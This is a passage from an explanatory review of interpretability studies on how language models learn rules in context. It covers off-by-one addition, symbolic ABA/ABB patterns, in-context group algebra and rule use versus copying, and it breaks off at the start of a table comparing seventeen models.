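If the model processed each demonstration in isolation, a weak or noisy signal from one would not affect the next. Hu and colleagues tested this with prompts in which all five demonstrations share the same k. At each output, they measured how strongly the residual stream pointed along the head's vector for that k. They then correlated these measurements between every pair of demonstrations over 100 prompts, which gives ten correlations for each k.

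Most of the correlations between the demonstrations' signals were negative. For an average k, the negative correlations added up to −2.01 and the positive ones to 0.27. When the signal from one demonstration was unusually strong, the others tended to be weaker. The team calls this self-correction, because later demonstrations tend to counteract an error from an early one.

To see how this could help, suppose five demonstrations should each contribute a signal of 1, for a total of 5, but the first contributes 1.4. If the other four still contribute 1 each, the total is 5.4, but if they contribute 0.9 each, the total is 5.

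The reported correlations imply a sizeable effect. Suppose that all five signals have the same variance σ² and receive equal attention. The variance of their sum is then

σ²(5 + 2 × (0.27 − 2.01)) = 1.52σ²,

compared with 5σ² for independent signals. The typical error in the total would be about 45% smaller.

The prompts with mixed constants cannot show self-correction, because they have no common k from which a signal could deviate. They do limit how strong self-correction can be, because each output still matched its own constant best. Earlier demonstrations therefore did not outweigh the current demonstration's own contribution.

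The term "self-correction" may also overstate the finding. The measurement covers only the strength of the signal for the correct k. A later demonstration might add less when earlier ones have already supplied enough, which would produce the same negative correlations without the model detecting any error. Hu and colleagues did not identify the heads that cause the effect or test what happens without it, and they describe the mechanism as unknown.

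In either case, information probably passes between demonstrations, since the team chose the inputs at random. This seems to differ from the reweighting that Wang and colleagues found, where neighbouring demonstrations mainly changed how much attention each one received. Hu and colleagues took their measurements before the final arrow's attention weights were applied, so the negative correlations concern the content at each position.

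### Off-by-one addition

With a hidden constant, the model has no usual answer to overcome, because "47 ->" is not a problem it knows. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, studied a task that does have one:

```
1+1=3
2+2=5
3+3=
```

The ordinary sum is 6, but the demonstrations imply 7. The team tested six models with 7 to 14 billion weights on numbers up to 999, with as many as 32 demonstrations. All six learned the altered rule to some extent and improved with more demonstrations. Llama-3 8B and Microsoft's Phi-4 were nearly perfect after eight.

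The correct answer to the query never appeared as the output of a demonstration. Without this restriction, a prompt might contain "4+2=7" before "3+3=", and a model could answer correctly by copying the 7. When Ye and colleagues allowed the answer to appear earlier, Mistral 7B and Gemma-2 9B scored higher, so copying would have inflated their results.

In a small experiment, three-layer transformers were trained on an equal mix of ordinary sums and sums that were two too high. They got 75.7% of off-by-one problems right, although they had never seen any, but only 16.0% and 10.6% on the two tasks in their training. They had apparently learned to give an answer one too high, midway between the two training tasks, whatever the prompt showed. The larger models cannot be doing this, since they give the ordinary sum when the demonstrations show ordinary addition.

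### Three groups of heads

Ye and colleagues looked more closely at Gemma-2 9B, using single-digit numbers. The model gave the off-by-one answer 33% of the time with four demonstrations and 86% with sixteen. They searched for the relevant heads with four demonstrations to save computing time, although the model usually failed on those prompts. They ran most of the later tests with sixteen.

Their method was path patching, a variant of activation patching in which the replaced activation affects only one chosen destination, such as the final logits or the values of a particular head. They took activations from a prompt with ordinary sums and inserted them into the matching off-by-one prompt. If this moved the answer from 7 back towards 6, the activation had helped to produce the extra 1. They kept every head that accounted for more than 2% of the difference between the two prompts and sorted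 the heads by where they attend:

| Group | Heads | Layers (of 0–41) | Position | Attends to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 8 | 29–38 | each demonstration's answer | the "=" just before it |
| Function-induction heads | 6 | 25–39 | the final "=" | the demonstrations' answers |
| Consolidation heads | 4 | 40–41 | the final "=" | the same position and the first token |

Ye and colleagues propose that the groups work together like this:

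1. At the "=" in "1+1=", the model has already worked out the ordinary answer, 2.
2. The next token is 3. Previous-token heads at that position look back to the "=" and record that the answer is one higher than expected.
3. At the final "=", function-induction heads attend to the earlier answers, fetch this difference and add it to the residual stream.
4. The model's own answer to "3+3=" is 6, and the difference turns it into 7. The consolidation heads settle the final output.

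The first two groups are arranged like the two heads in ordinary induction. An induction head would fetch the token 3 and copy it, whereas these heads fetch the change from 2 to 3 and apply it to another number. This is why Ye and colleagues call the mechanism function induction.

One of the six function-induction heads, in layer 39, accounted for 27% of the difference. The heads had different effects when the team added their outputs to a neutral prompt such as "2=2, 3=", where the natural answer is 3. The team also included three heads that had narrowly missed the 2% limit. The head in layer 39 raised the logit of 4. Another lowered the logit of 3, a third lowered that of 2, and a fourth raised those of all the digits above 3. None of these effects alone amounts to "add one", but the sum of the nine heads' outputs favoured the next digit up.

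Other parts of the account are less certain. In the same kind of test, the previous-token heads raised the logits of both x + 1 and x − 1, so it isn't clear that they record which way the answer differs. The order of the layers is also a problem, because one function-induction head is in layer 25 but the earliest previous-token head on the list is in layer 29. Information cannot flow back to an earlier layer, so the head in layer 25 must get the rule from a source the search did not find.

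Together, the consolidation heads made the ordinary answer more likely and the off-by-one answer less likely, so they worked against the function-induction heads. Ye and colleagues suggest that the consolidation heads weigh the two answers against each other, but say they do not understand why such heads exist.

### Restoring ordinary addition

To test whether the model needs the function-induction heads, Ye and colleagues replaced the outputs of all six heads with their outputs on the matching prompt of ordinary sums. Off-by-one accuracy fell from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum 100% of the time, even though the prompt still contained sixteen demonstrations of the wrong sum. Replacing the outputs of six random heads changed very little.

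Setting the six outputs to zero or replacing them with averages gave the same 0% and 100%. These checks were needed because the heads are also active when the sums are ordinary, so the original replacement outputs might themselves have pushed the model towards ordinary addition. Removing the previous-token heads also restored ordinary addition almost completely. The model evidently computes the normal sum whatever the demonstrations show, and a separate set of components changes it afterwards. When Ye and colleagues converted the intermediate residual stream into logits, the results for ordinary and off-by-one prompts began to diverge clearly only after layer 25 of 42.

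These heads are necessary for the altered rule, but the three groups together do not fully account for it. Take the margin as log P(7) − log P(6), or the equivalent for other sums:

| What runs | Average margin (nats) |
|---|---|
| Whole model, ordinary prompts | −7.17 |
| Whole model, off-by-one prompts | +1.26 |
| Only the three groups, off-by-one prompts | −0.56 |

The three groups reproduce 78% of the change from −7.17 to +1.26. The margin is still negative, so on average the model still slightly favours the ordinary sum. A further search found six more heads that raised the share to 89%, which would put the margin at about +0.3.

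Llama-3 8B, Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B contain the same three groups of heads, although Mistral's consolidation heads are weak. In Llama-2, the function-induction heads together come closer to adding two than to adding one. This may be why Llama-2 answered only 6% of the single-digit problems correctly.

### No overlap with function-vector heads

Because function-induction heads, like function-vector heads, carry a task from the demonstrations to the last position, Ye and colleagues compared the two in Llama-2 7B. The ten strongest function-vector heads reported by Todd and colleagues are in layers 9 to 16, while the function-induction heads are in layers 29 to 31.

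This shows that off-by-one addition uses different heads from tasks such as antonyms and capitals, but it is weaker evidence that the mechanism is of a different kind. The list from Todd and colleagues comes from other tasks and from the method that missed most of the useful heads in the hidden-constant experiment. The comparison also relies on the model that was worst at off-by-one addition. Ye and colleagues think that function-induction heads may be a special type of function-vector head, one that models use when a second step depends on the result of the first.

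### The same heads in other tasks

If these heads store only one fact, that sums are sometimes one too high, they should be useless elsewhere. Ye and colleagues tested them on four other tasks, each with an ordinary and an altered version:

- In off-by-two addition, the answer is two too high. The team also tried answers that were one or two too low.
- In shifted multiple choice, the demonstrations give the letter after the correct one, so that a question with the correct answer B has the output C.
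- In the Caesar cipher, each letter becomes the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, as in "c -> e".
- In base-8 addition, the digits run only from 0 to 7, so 25 + 16 = 43.

Gemma-2 could do all four tasks to some extent. Removing the six heads lowered its accuracy on the altered version of each, and it often gave the ordinary answer instead. Without the six heads, accuracy was still 12% on shifted multiple choice and 36% on a cipher with a shift of two. Both fell to about zero when the team also removed the three weaker heads, which may have more to do with letters than with numbers.

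The heads' output also changes with the rule. The head in layer 25 strongly promotes an answer two higher when the demonstrations are two too high, and two lower when they are two too low. When they are off by one, it mostly suppresses the ordinary answer. The heads therefore seem to carry whichever shift the prompt demonstrates, at least for small shifts. Gemma-2 had trouble with larger ones. In the cipher, it did reasonably well only with shifts of up to two places backwards or three forwards, and with a shift of 13. It may have learned the shift of 13 in pretraining, because that cipher, known as ROT13, is commonly used to hide spoilers online.

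Base-8 addition shows where this mechanism runs out. For the two-digit problems in this test, the correct answer is the ordinary sum when the units add up to less than 8, and the ordinary sum plus two otherwise. Ye and colleagues ran 100 prompts with 32 demonstrations for each of three cases:

| Units add up to | Example | Ordinary sum | Correct digits changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| less than 8 | 60+16=76 | 76 | 93% (none needed) |
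| 8 or 9 | 13+35=50 | 48 | 16% (both digits) |
| 10 or more | 25+16=43 | 41 | 14% (units digit only) |

The model mostly gave the ordinary sum. It sometimes added two but had not learned when to do it. Without the function-induction heads, it left both digits unchanged every time in all three cases. A single accuracy figure for base-8 addition would not show this, because ordinary addition gives the right answer to every problem of the first kind.

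All of these tasks involve a shift along an ordered list of numbers or letters, and Ye and colleagues do not claim that the same heads can carry other functions. They connect their results with earlier work by Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt on rotated labels, where "business" becomes "science", for example. In that work, the early layers pointed to the true label and late heads then replaced it with the rotated one. Suppressing such heads might help keep a model truthful when a prompt contains false examples, but Ye and colleagues note that it could also damage useful abilities, since the same kind of head helps with ciphers and base-8 sums.

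### Supplying a number and correcting an answer

In both arithmetic tasks, heads at the last position read the rule from the outputs of earlier demonstrations. At those outputs, the model has already paired y with x as a difference in the hidden-constant task, and the sum shown with the ordinary sum in off-by-one addition. Only off-by-one addition then requires the model to override an answer it already has.

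This could explain why the heads are at different depths. In Llama-3-8B, Hu and colleagues found the important heads in layers 13 and 15, while Ye and colleagues found function-induction heads in layers 23 and 26. The constant k has to be available early because the model needs it to compute the sum, whereas a correction is useful only after the sum has been computed. The comparison is inexact because one team used the instruction-tuned model and the other the base model, and they searched for heads in different ways. Running both tasks in one model with one method would show whether the tasks cause the difference in depth.

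The need to override a known sum may also explain why so many demonstrations help. One example, "1+1=3", is enough to suggest "add one", and fifteen more add no new information about the size of the shift. But if each demonstration adds a little to the margin, sixteen might outweigh the ordinary sum where four do not, which fits the rise from 33% to 86% in Gemma-2. Ye and colleagues did not measure each demonstration's contribution, so this is a guess.

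### When the rule is ordinary addition

The demonstrations have a different role when the arithmetic follows the usual rules. Polyakov, Hepting and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability Analysis of Arithmetic In-Context Learning in Large Language Models*, gave four models a single demonstration before a problem with three numbers, as in "1 + 3 + 4 = 8. 6 + 6 + 3 =". Here too, information passed mainly from the demonstration's result to the final "=". On problems that Pythia-12B could solve only with the demonstration, changing the result to a wrong number such as 15 lowered accuracy from 100% to 37.4%, and writing the correct result as "eight" lowered it to 30.6%. Replacing the three numbers with unrelated words, but keeping the result, lowered it only to 69.4%. Polyakov and colleagues conclude that the format of the demonstration matters more than whether its arithmetic is right. The difference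 between 37.4% and 30.6% is weak evidence for that, and both changes lowered accuracy greatly. Their results with function vectors are stronger evidence. A single vector averaged over demonstrations of several operations raised Pythia's accuracy on problems written in digits from 48.6% to 64.3%, as much as a real demonstration did. Such a vector can hardly specify which operation to use, so it probably conveys what kind of answer to give. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, the vector raised accuracy from 30.0% to only 55.0%, compared with 76.7% for a real demonstration.

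## Rules over tokens that have no fixed meaning

The arithmetic prompts hide only the rule. The numeral 47 still means 47, so the model can use what it learned about numbers in training. Other tasks take away that help too, because each token's role depends only on its relations to other tokens in the same prompt. The simplest use patterns such as ABA, where the third item repeats the first, and ABB, where it repeats the second:

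```
iac ^ ilege ^ iac
ptest ^ yi ^ ptest
ks ^ ixe ^
```

These demonstrations follow ABA, so the answer is "ks". If they followed ABB ("iac ^ ilege ^ ilege"), the answer would be "ixe". The tokens are random pieces of text, and no token appears in more than one line. In the nonce-label prompts, the model could copy "quil" from a demonstration, but here no demonstration contains the answer. The model can only use the demonstrations to learn which of the query's tokens to repeat.

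Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, borrowed the task from psychology, where Marcus and colleagues used such patterns in 1999 to study rule learning in seven-month-old infants. With two demonstrations, Llama-3.1 70B answered 95% of the prompts correctly. Literal induction cannot explain this, because the last token is "^" and each earlier "^" was followed by a wrong answer ("ilege", "iac", "yi" or "ptest").

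### Three stages in pretrained models

Yang and colleagues propose that three groups of attention heads solve the task in turn:

1. *Symbol abstraction heads*, in the early layers, work at the third item of each demonstration. At the second "iac", they attend to the first "iac" and record that the item repeats the one in first place.
2. *Symbolic induction heads*, in the middle layers, work at the final "^". They attend to the third items of the demonstrations and bring back the role recorded there, which becomes the prediction for the missing item.
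3. *Retrieval heads*, in later layers, also work at the final "^". They find the token in the query that has the predicted role and copy its identity. With ABA they attend to "ks", and with ABB to "ixe".

The first stage relies on a head's keys and values encoding different information. Its queries and keys can encode which token is where, so the head can attend from one "iac" to another. Its values can encode a token's place within the line. If nearly all the attention falls on the first item, the head's output is roughly W_O v_first, where v_first is the value for "first place". The output is then roughly the same for "iac" and "ptest", although the tokens have nothing in common.

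The first stage is a form of pairing, and the second is aggregation. The nonce-label lookup ends there because the label it retrieves is the answer. Here the model retrieves a role, so it needs a third stage to find the token that fills that role. This requires the positions of "ks" and "ixe" to contain some information about their roles. Yang and colleagues assume that they do, based on earlier work by Feng and Steinhardt on how models track which attribute belongs to which name.

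### Moving a role without its token

To separate roles from tokens, the team patched activations between prompts like these (shown with one demonstration instead of two):

| Rule | Demonstration | Query | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | iac ^ ilege ^ iac | ks ^ ixe ^ | ks |
| ABB | ilege ^ iac ^ iac | ixe ^ ks ^ | ks |

Both demonstrations end in "iac" and both answers are "ks", but "iac" repeats the first item in the ABA prompt and the second item in the ABB prompt. Suppose an experimenter patches a head from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt. If the head carries a token, the answer should stay "ks". If it carries a role, the model should now repeat the second item of "ks ^ ixe ^" and answer "ixe". That answer is wrong for both original prompts, so the patch cannot have copied it from the ABB prompt.

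These patches had an effect at the demonstrations' third items in early layers and at the final position in middle layers. To find the retrieval heads, the team used two prompts with the same rule and swapped the query's tokens. Patching between these prompts had an effect at the final position in later layers. The attention patterns also matched the proposal and were sharper for the second demonstration than for the first.

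Removing the highest-scoring heads of any of the three types quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero. As a control, the team removed the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers, and had to remove nearly all the heads in the model to get the same effect. This control is lenient because the lowest-scoring heads are the least likely to matter. Removing random heads from the same layers, as Gao and Gao did, would be stricter.

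The roles are not completely abstract. Yang and colleagues found that in the first two stages, the heads' outputs were mostly similar across prompts when the role was the same, but also somewhat similar when the token was the same. They describe the model as carrying out an approximate version of the three stages. Their term for a role, "variable", may also suggest more than this task requires. In ABA and ABB, role A is always the first item and role B the second, so a model only needs to encode the item's place in the line.

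The symbolic induction heads were largely the same heads that supply function vectors. Across all heads, the scores for these two functions had a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.13 for symbolic and ordinary induction. It is therefore fairly clear that, for this task, a function vector indicates which role comes next. The low correlation between symbolic and ordinary induction also fits Yin and Steinhardt's finding that ordinary induction heads matter less than function-vector heads in prompts with demonstrations.

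The team looked for the same stages in 13 models, using this task as well as letter-string and word analogies. The evidence was strong in the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families and unclear in GPT-2, the oldest of the four families.

### What additional demonstrations do

In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Wessel (2026) studied how the circuit develops as demonstrations accumulate. This cannot be observed in a model that already gets 95% right, so Wessel used smaller models that need more demonstrations. Gemma-2 2B got 17% of ABA prompts right with one demonstration, 93% with four and 99% with ten.

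In Gemma, adding demonstrations mostly strengthened the heads already in use rather than bringing in new ones. From one prompt length to the next, at least four of the five strongest heads stayed the same in both the symbolic induction and retrieval stages. The abstraction stage was less stable, with three to five staying the same. On ABB prompts, the effect of the strongest symbolic induction head grew from 0.9 nats with one demonstration to 7.4 nats with ten.

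Llama-3.1 8B showed similar growth, but Qwen3-4B did not. The effect of Qwen's strongest symbolic induction head rose from 2.2 nats with one demonstration to 3.5 with two, then fell to 1.7 with ten. Wessel suggests that Qwen spreads the computation over more heads as the prompt gets longer.

To test whether the circuit can already function when accuracy is low, Wessel took activations from prompts with ten demonstrations and patched them into shorter ones. These are Gemma's scores on ABA:

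| Heads patched | No demonstrations | One demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 17% |
| Random heads | under 1% | 9% |
| Retrieval heads | 18% | 67% |
| Symbolic induction heads | 31% | 71% |
| Symbolic induction heads, from a prompt with other tokens | 23% | 54% |
| All available stages | 56% | 88% |

With no demonstrations, the prompt is only "ks ^ ixe ^", so it has no third items at which to patch the abstraction heads. Patching 16 heads from the other two stages, out of 208 in the model, raised accuracy from 1% to 56%. Given this same prompt, the model tended to output "ks" when the patched activations came from an ABA prompt and "ixe" when they came from an ABB prompt.

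The 56% probably overstates how much of the rule these patches transfer. The longer prompt ends with the same query, so its retrieval heads already hold the answer. Wessel argues that the patch does more than insert this answer, because retrieval heads alone reach only 18%. But the inserted answer could still contribute to the combined result. The row with other tokens avoids this problem because those prompts do not contain "ks". It gives 23%, which is still far above 1%. In Llama, activations from prompts with other tokens worked as well as those from matched prompts. In Qwen, they gave about half the improvement on ABB and almost none on ABA when the target had no demonstrations.

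A function vector provides cleaner evidence. Wessel averaged the outputs of 29 heads over many ABA prompts, so that the average would not encode any particular answer, and added the result to prompts without demonstrations. The vector raised accuracy to only 2% at its normal strength, but to 86% at 25 times that strength. A random vector of the same length gave 0%. Removing the retrieval heads lowered the 86% to 13%, while removing the symbolic induction heads lowered it only to 65%. With ABB, removing the symbolic induction heads made no difference. The vector can therefore replace much of the second stage, but the model still needs the third stage to turn the role into a token.

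Wessel concludes that demonstrations supply input to a circuit that is already in the weights. This must be true in one sense, because no prompt changes the weights. Beyond that, the experiments show that Gemma and Llama use largely the same heads at low and high accuracy, and that the circuit's later stages can respond to a strong enough signal even when the prompt has no demonstrations.

Wessel also tried letter strings, where "a b c" becomes "a b d" and the model must change "d e f" in the same way. The strongest symbolic induction and retrieval heads in Gemma were the same as for ABA and ABB, but the abstraction heads were different. This makes sense if abstraction heads detect particular relations, since "comes next in the alphabet" is a different relation from "is the same token". However, letters have a fixed order, so the model can use pretraining knowledge in this task.

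### Training small models on the patterns

Pretraining involves too much text for researchers to identify why such heads develop. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) therefore trained networks from scratch on only the ABA and ABB patterns. Each prompt had a three-token demonstration followed by two query tokens, with no separators, and the network had to predict the sixth token. Most experiments used a 12-layer transformer with the dimensions of the smallest GPT-2.

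These transformers developed abstraction heads in an early layer but no symbolic induction or retrieval heads. They seemed to apply the rule through a rotation at the last position. For example, the residual stream there could keep the query's first token in one set of directions and its second token in another, with the output reading only from the second set. The correct token would already be in place for ABB, while for ABA the later layers would rotate the stream to move the first token into the directions that the output reads.

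Simple classifiers gave results consistent with this. Li and Webb trained them on ABA prompts to detect whether the query's first token was the correct answer, then tested them on ABB prompts, and vice versa. The classifiers' predictions always depended on the token's role in the first five layers, and on whether it was the correct answer in the last five. The information at that position therefore changes from roles to an answer partway through the network.

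To measure how cleanly a network represents the rule, Li and Webb changed the activation z at the demonstration's third token, in every layer at once:

z → z − (average for ABA) + (average for ABB)

The *flip rate* is how often this changes an ABA prompt's answer to the one ABB would give, or the reverse when the averages are exchanged. A high flip rate means that the same change works whatever the tokens are. Four kinds of variety in the training data affected it:

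| Training condition | Less variety | Flip rate | More variety | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of different prompts | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Number of different tokens | 50 | 0% | 500 or more | near 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Share of tokens that appear in only one role | 100% | near 0% | 0% | 98% |

Some of these comparisons are less informative than others. With 200 training prompts, the networks failed on new prompts, so they had not learned a general rule that the intervention could flip. The ten rules were patterns of five tokens, such as ABCBA, while the two rules were patterns of three, so length may explain part of the difference between the ten-rule and two-rule results.

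The last row is more informative, because every network passed the ordinary test. If some tokens appear only as A and others only as B, a network can learn which tokens belong to which role and ignore the relations between them. Li and Webb swapped the two sets of tokens at test time. When each token had only one role in training, networks trained with 100 tokens failed this test, but networks trained with a much larger vocabulary passed it.

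Li and Webb took the figures in the table when each network first reached 95% accuracy. When they kept training the networks with 50 or 100 tokens, the flip rate eventually rose sharply in those too, so a limited vocabulary delayed the general solution but did not prevent it.

The design of the network mattered less. The flip rate stayed at 100% when each head used one matrix for queries, keys and values, and was about 90% when a small network replaced the product of the query and key vectors. Even an MLP with no attention, which received all the tokens at once, reached 100% in all five runs, though it needed about twice as many training steps as the transformer.

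Li and Webb conclude that varied data, more than architecture, drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms, but one of their results complicates this. With 50 tokens, a two-layer transformer had a flip rate of 96% when it first solved the task, compared with 0% for the twelve-layer one, so the size of the network can evidently matter as much as the data. A flip rate of 100% is also limited evidence for symbols. It shows that the network stores which of two rules applies in a form that does not depend on the tokens, and a single yes-or-no signal is enough for that. How the plain MLP uses this signal is still unknown.

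In a second task, the networks had to track which attribute belonged to which name. In "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", for example, the answer is "tall", though the experiment used arbitrary tokens instead of these words. The flip rate fell in this task too, from 100% to 44%, when training tied every token to one role. The plain MLP again matched the transformer.

### Letters that stand for group elements

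With ABA and ABB, the model only has to repeat the right token. *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) introduces a task with a much richer set of relations. Its letters stand for elements of mathematical groups, and which letter stands for which element changes in every sequence.

A group is a set of elements with an operation that combines any two of them into an element of the same set. The operation must be associative, so that (xy)z = x(yz). One element, the identity, must leave every element it is combined with unchanged. Each element must also have an inverse, which combines with it to give the identity.

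A small example is addition with the numbers 0, 1 and 2, starting again from 0 after 2, so that 2 + 2 = 1. If q stands for 0, r for 1 and p for 2, the whole group fits in one table:

| First element | combined with q | combined with r | combined with p |
|---|---|---|---|
| q | q | r | p |
| r | r | p | q |
| p | p | q | r |

In one sequence, the fact "rp=q" means that 1 + 2 = 0 modulo 3. In the next, r might stand for 0, or for a quarter turn of a square. The prompt contains only a list of facts written in letters, and the model has to complete the last one.

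Suppose the list contains "qp=p" and the query is "qr=". Since q leaves p unchanged, q must be the identity, so the answer is r. This works even if no earlier fact combines q with r.

Now suppose the query is "rr=" and the list contains "rq=r" and "rp=q". Combining r with two different elements always gives different results, because applying r's inverse to a result recovers the original element. This is the cancellation law, and it means that each letter appears exactly once in each row of the table. The two facts rule out r and q, so the answer is p, even if no earlier fact has p as its result.

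Todd and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on sequences of this kind, so their results concern what a transformer can learn from the task, not how a pretrained language model handles it. Their main model had four layers. Each training sequence contained 200 facts written using a set of 16 letters, often with facts from several groups. Each group was either cyclic, like the one above, with 3 to 10 elements, or made up of the rotations and reflections of a triangle, square or pentagon.

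Many of the later facts in a long sequence repeat earlier ones, so the team also tested queries whose two letters had not yet appeared together in either order. With enough facts, the model answered these almost perfectly, including those from eight-element groups it had not seen in training.

### Which strategies can solve which problems

A correct answer does not show which inference the model made. Todd and colleagues wrote programs for five strategies and counted how many problems each could solve. They also built a test set for each strategy, with the facts it needs and without the easier routes of copying:

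| Strategy | Random sequences it can solve | Sequences without copying it can solve | Model's accuracy on the targeted set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy an identical fact | 67.9% | – | 100% |
| Copy a fact with the two letters exchanged | 12.1% | – | 98% |
| Recognise the identity | 4.2% | 28.7% | 99% |
| Rule out answers by cancellation | 2.7% | 39.1% | 97% |
| Combine facts by associativity | 3.6% | 16.9% | 60.2% |
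| All five | 90.4% | 84.7% | – |

The shares are averages over sequences of different lengths, and the accuracies are for 50 facts. The first two targeted sets allowed copying. The model averaged 92.4% on random sequences and 87.3% on those without copying, so the five strategies could account for nearly all of its success.

The programs ran in the order shown, and each share counts only the problems that earlier programs had not solved. The 16.9% for associativity therefore excludes problems already solved by identity or cancellation, and it could be larger in a different order. The shares also show what each strategy could solve, not how often the model used it.

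Associativity requires a chain of facts. In the small group above, "pp=r", "rp=q" and "qp=p" are enough to work out "rr=":

rr = r(pp) = (rp)p = qp = p

On such problems, the model was right only about 60% of the time. Among models of different sizes, those that got at least 93% on the main test without copying scored from 52% to 88% on associativity. A model can apparently do well overall without learning associativity reliably, perhaps because a long enough list usually allows one of the other inferences.

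Accuracy on the cancellation set was 57% with 5 facts, 97% with 50 and 76% with 200, so "near-perfect on four of the five sets" is true at 50 facts but not at every length. The two copying sets and the identity set stayed at 89% or above throughout.

### How the trained model rules out answers

One head in the last layer does most of the copying. Patching this head from a sequence that contains an identical fact into one that doesn't raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.91 on average, while no other head raised it by more than 0.08. The same head also copies facts with the letters swapped. This gives the correct answer in cyclic groups but may not in groups of rotations and reflections, where order matters. In those groups, the head promoted the correct answer only 32.5% of the time when a swapped fact was available. It usually promoted whichever letter it attended to.

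For a query such as "qr=", another head raises the logits of both q and r. If one letter is the identity, the answer is the other. The copying head then attends to earlier facts that show q is the identity and lowers q's logit, which leaves r.

Todd and colleagues produced this behaviour in queries that did not contain the identity. They first shifted the last attention layer's output along a direction that separates identity queries from others. The model then answered with one of the query's own letters 99.2% of the time, but gave the two letters nearly equal logits. When they also inserted a false fact suggesting that the left-hand letter was the identity, the model chose the right-hand letter 96.1% of the time. When the false fact was about the right-hand letter instead, the model chose the left-hand one 79.6% of the time.

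Cancellation also combines promotion and suppression. The model raises the logits of all letters that seem to belong to the query's group, then lowers those that earlier facts rule out. One head puts about 74% of its attention on the answers of facts that share the query's left letter and lowers those answers' logits. Another head does the same for facts that share the right letter, with about 57% of its attention.

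With made-up numbers, suppose that q, r and p each gain 4 logits for belonging to the group, and that "rq=r" and "rp=q" each subtract 3 from the logit of their own answer. Then p has 4 and the other two have 1 each, which gives p about 91% of the probability among the three. The model still adds up evidence at the last position, but here the relevant demonstrations count against their own outputs, whereas in the nonce-label prompts readers mostly raise the labels they attend to.

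To test this account, the team learned a 16-dimensional subspace for the group's letters (the candidates) and another for the letters already ruled out. They then moved the contents of one subspace between sequences, so that the candidates came from one sequence and the exclusions from another. If the account is right, the model should answer with the candidate that isn't excluded. It did so more than 99% of the time when the team moved the candidates. Moving the exclusions worked equally well, but only after the team left out queries with the identity, which supports the idea that the model handles those separately.

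The model could use cancellation even when the letters did not form a group. In a quasigroup, each letter appears once in every row and column of the operation table, but the operation need not be associative. The model scored at most 50% on quasigroup queries whose answers it could not copy, but up to 100% on those that cancellation alone could settle. In structures with no such constraints, its accuracy without copying was near zero.

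The model learned these abilities in a consistent order. It first learned the format and which letters belong together, then to copy identical facts, then to copy facts with the letters swapped. Todd and colleagues found that identity and cancellation improved together after that, possibly because both rely on suppressing answers, and that associativity came last.

### Why the letters have no number code

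A cyclic group of ten elements has the same structure as the units digit in addition, but the periodic codes that Hu and colleagues found for a hidden constant require each token to have a fixed place in the cycle. The numeral 7 can keep its place in every prompt, so training can store that place in the token's embedding. The letter r stands for 1 in one sequence and 0 in the next, so its embedding can't contain a useful position.

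Model size alone does not explain the difference, because small transformers trained on addition within a cycle, with a fixed meaning for each token, also develop periodic codes, as Nanda and colleagues showed in 2023. Todd and colleagues found that their model compared letters and ruled out answers, which works without determining which number a letter represents. In principle, a model could instead work out each letter's place in the cycle from the facts and then calculate with periodic codes.

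## Telling rule use from copying

In many tasks, as with the algebra sequences, a correct answer does not show how the model found it. When the query resembles a demonstration and the rule gives both the same output, a model that copies the demonstration's output will give the same answer as one that applies the rule.

To separate the two, an experimenter needs a query on which they disagree. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, built one from nonce words with endings, in the manner of Berko's wug test:

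```
small dap = dap-il
big trum = trum-or
one fen = fen-um
many pab = pab-nak
small one gib = gib-il-um
small many vok = vok-il-nak
big one zud = zud-or-um
big many wug =
```

The first four lines define an ending for each of four words: "-il" for small, "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. The next three lines show three of the four possible combinations, and the query asks for the fourth. Applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak". The closest demonstration is "big one zud", which also begins with "big", and copying its endings gives "wug-or-um".

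The prompts in the experiments are longer, with two lines of each kind in random order. Each prompt has new nonce words, new endings and a new choice of missing combination, so information from other prompts can't help the model.

"Rule" is used in a weak sense here. The ending "-nak" is already in the prompt, and a model can find it by looking up "many", much as Gao and Gao's models find "quil" by looking up a class. The correct answer requires two such lookups and a way to join the results, so it too consists of copied pieces. A model that uses the rule selects a separate ending for each word of the query, whereas a model that only copies takes a whole pattern from one demonstration.

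### The copy probability and the blocking test

Let p_rule be the probability of "wug-or-nak" and p_copy that of "wug-or-um". The copy probability is the copied answer's share of the two:

P(copy) = p_copy / (p_copy + p_rule)

If the model gives "wug-or-um" a probability of 0.06 and "wug-or-nak" 0.02, P(copy) is 0.75 and the margin m = log p_rule − log p_copy is about −1.1 nats. Either measure can be calculated from the other, since P(copy) = 1/(1 + e^m).

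P(copy) leaves out everything else the model might write, so Yang and colleagues added two stricter measures. Four-choice accuracy requires "wug-or-nak" to be more probable than "wug-or-um", "wug-il-nak" and "wug-il-um", and random guessing scores 25%. Exact generation requires the model to write the whole form without a list of candidates.

To find out which part of the prompt determines the answer, the team stopped the position where the answer begins from attending to chosen tokens, while leaving those tokens in the prompt. They blocked either the closest ending (the "-um" in "zud-or-um") or the requested value (the "many" in the query), and compared the effects on the margin:

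D = average of (|change in m with the closest ending blocked| − |change in m with the requested value blocked|)

D is positive when the closest ending has more influence than the requested value, and negative when it has less. In Qwen3-8B, blocking the closest ending changed the margin by 0.87 nats and blocking the requested value changed it by 10.41, so D was −9.54.

Blocking one span could reverse a model's preference. In Pythia-2.8B, an older open model, blocking the closest ending raised the margin from −2.1 to +2.6 nats. In Qwen3-8B, blocking "many" lowered it from +8.9 to −1.5. A model that uses the definitions would be expected to show a large drop, because it can't identify the required form without "many". Blocking unrelated lines had little effect in either model.

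### Seventeen models

Six of the seventeen models had a P(copy) of at least 0.70, eight were at 0.30 or below, and three were in between. These are examples from across the range:

| Model | P(copy) | Four-choice accuracy | Writes the correct form | Stops after one ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
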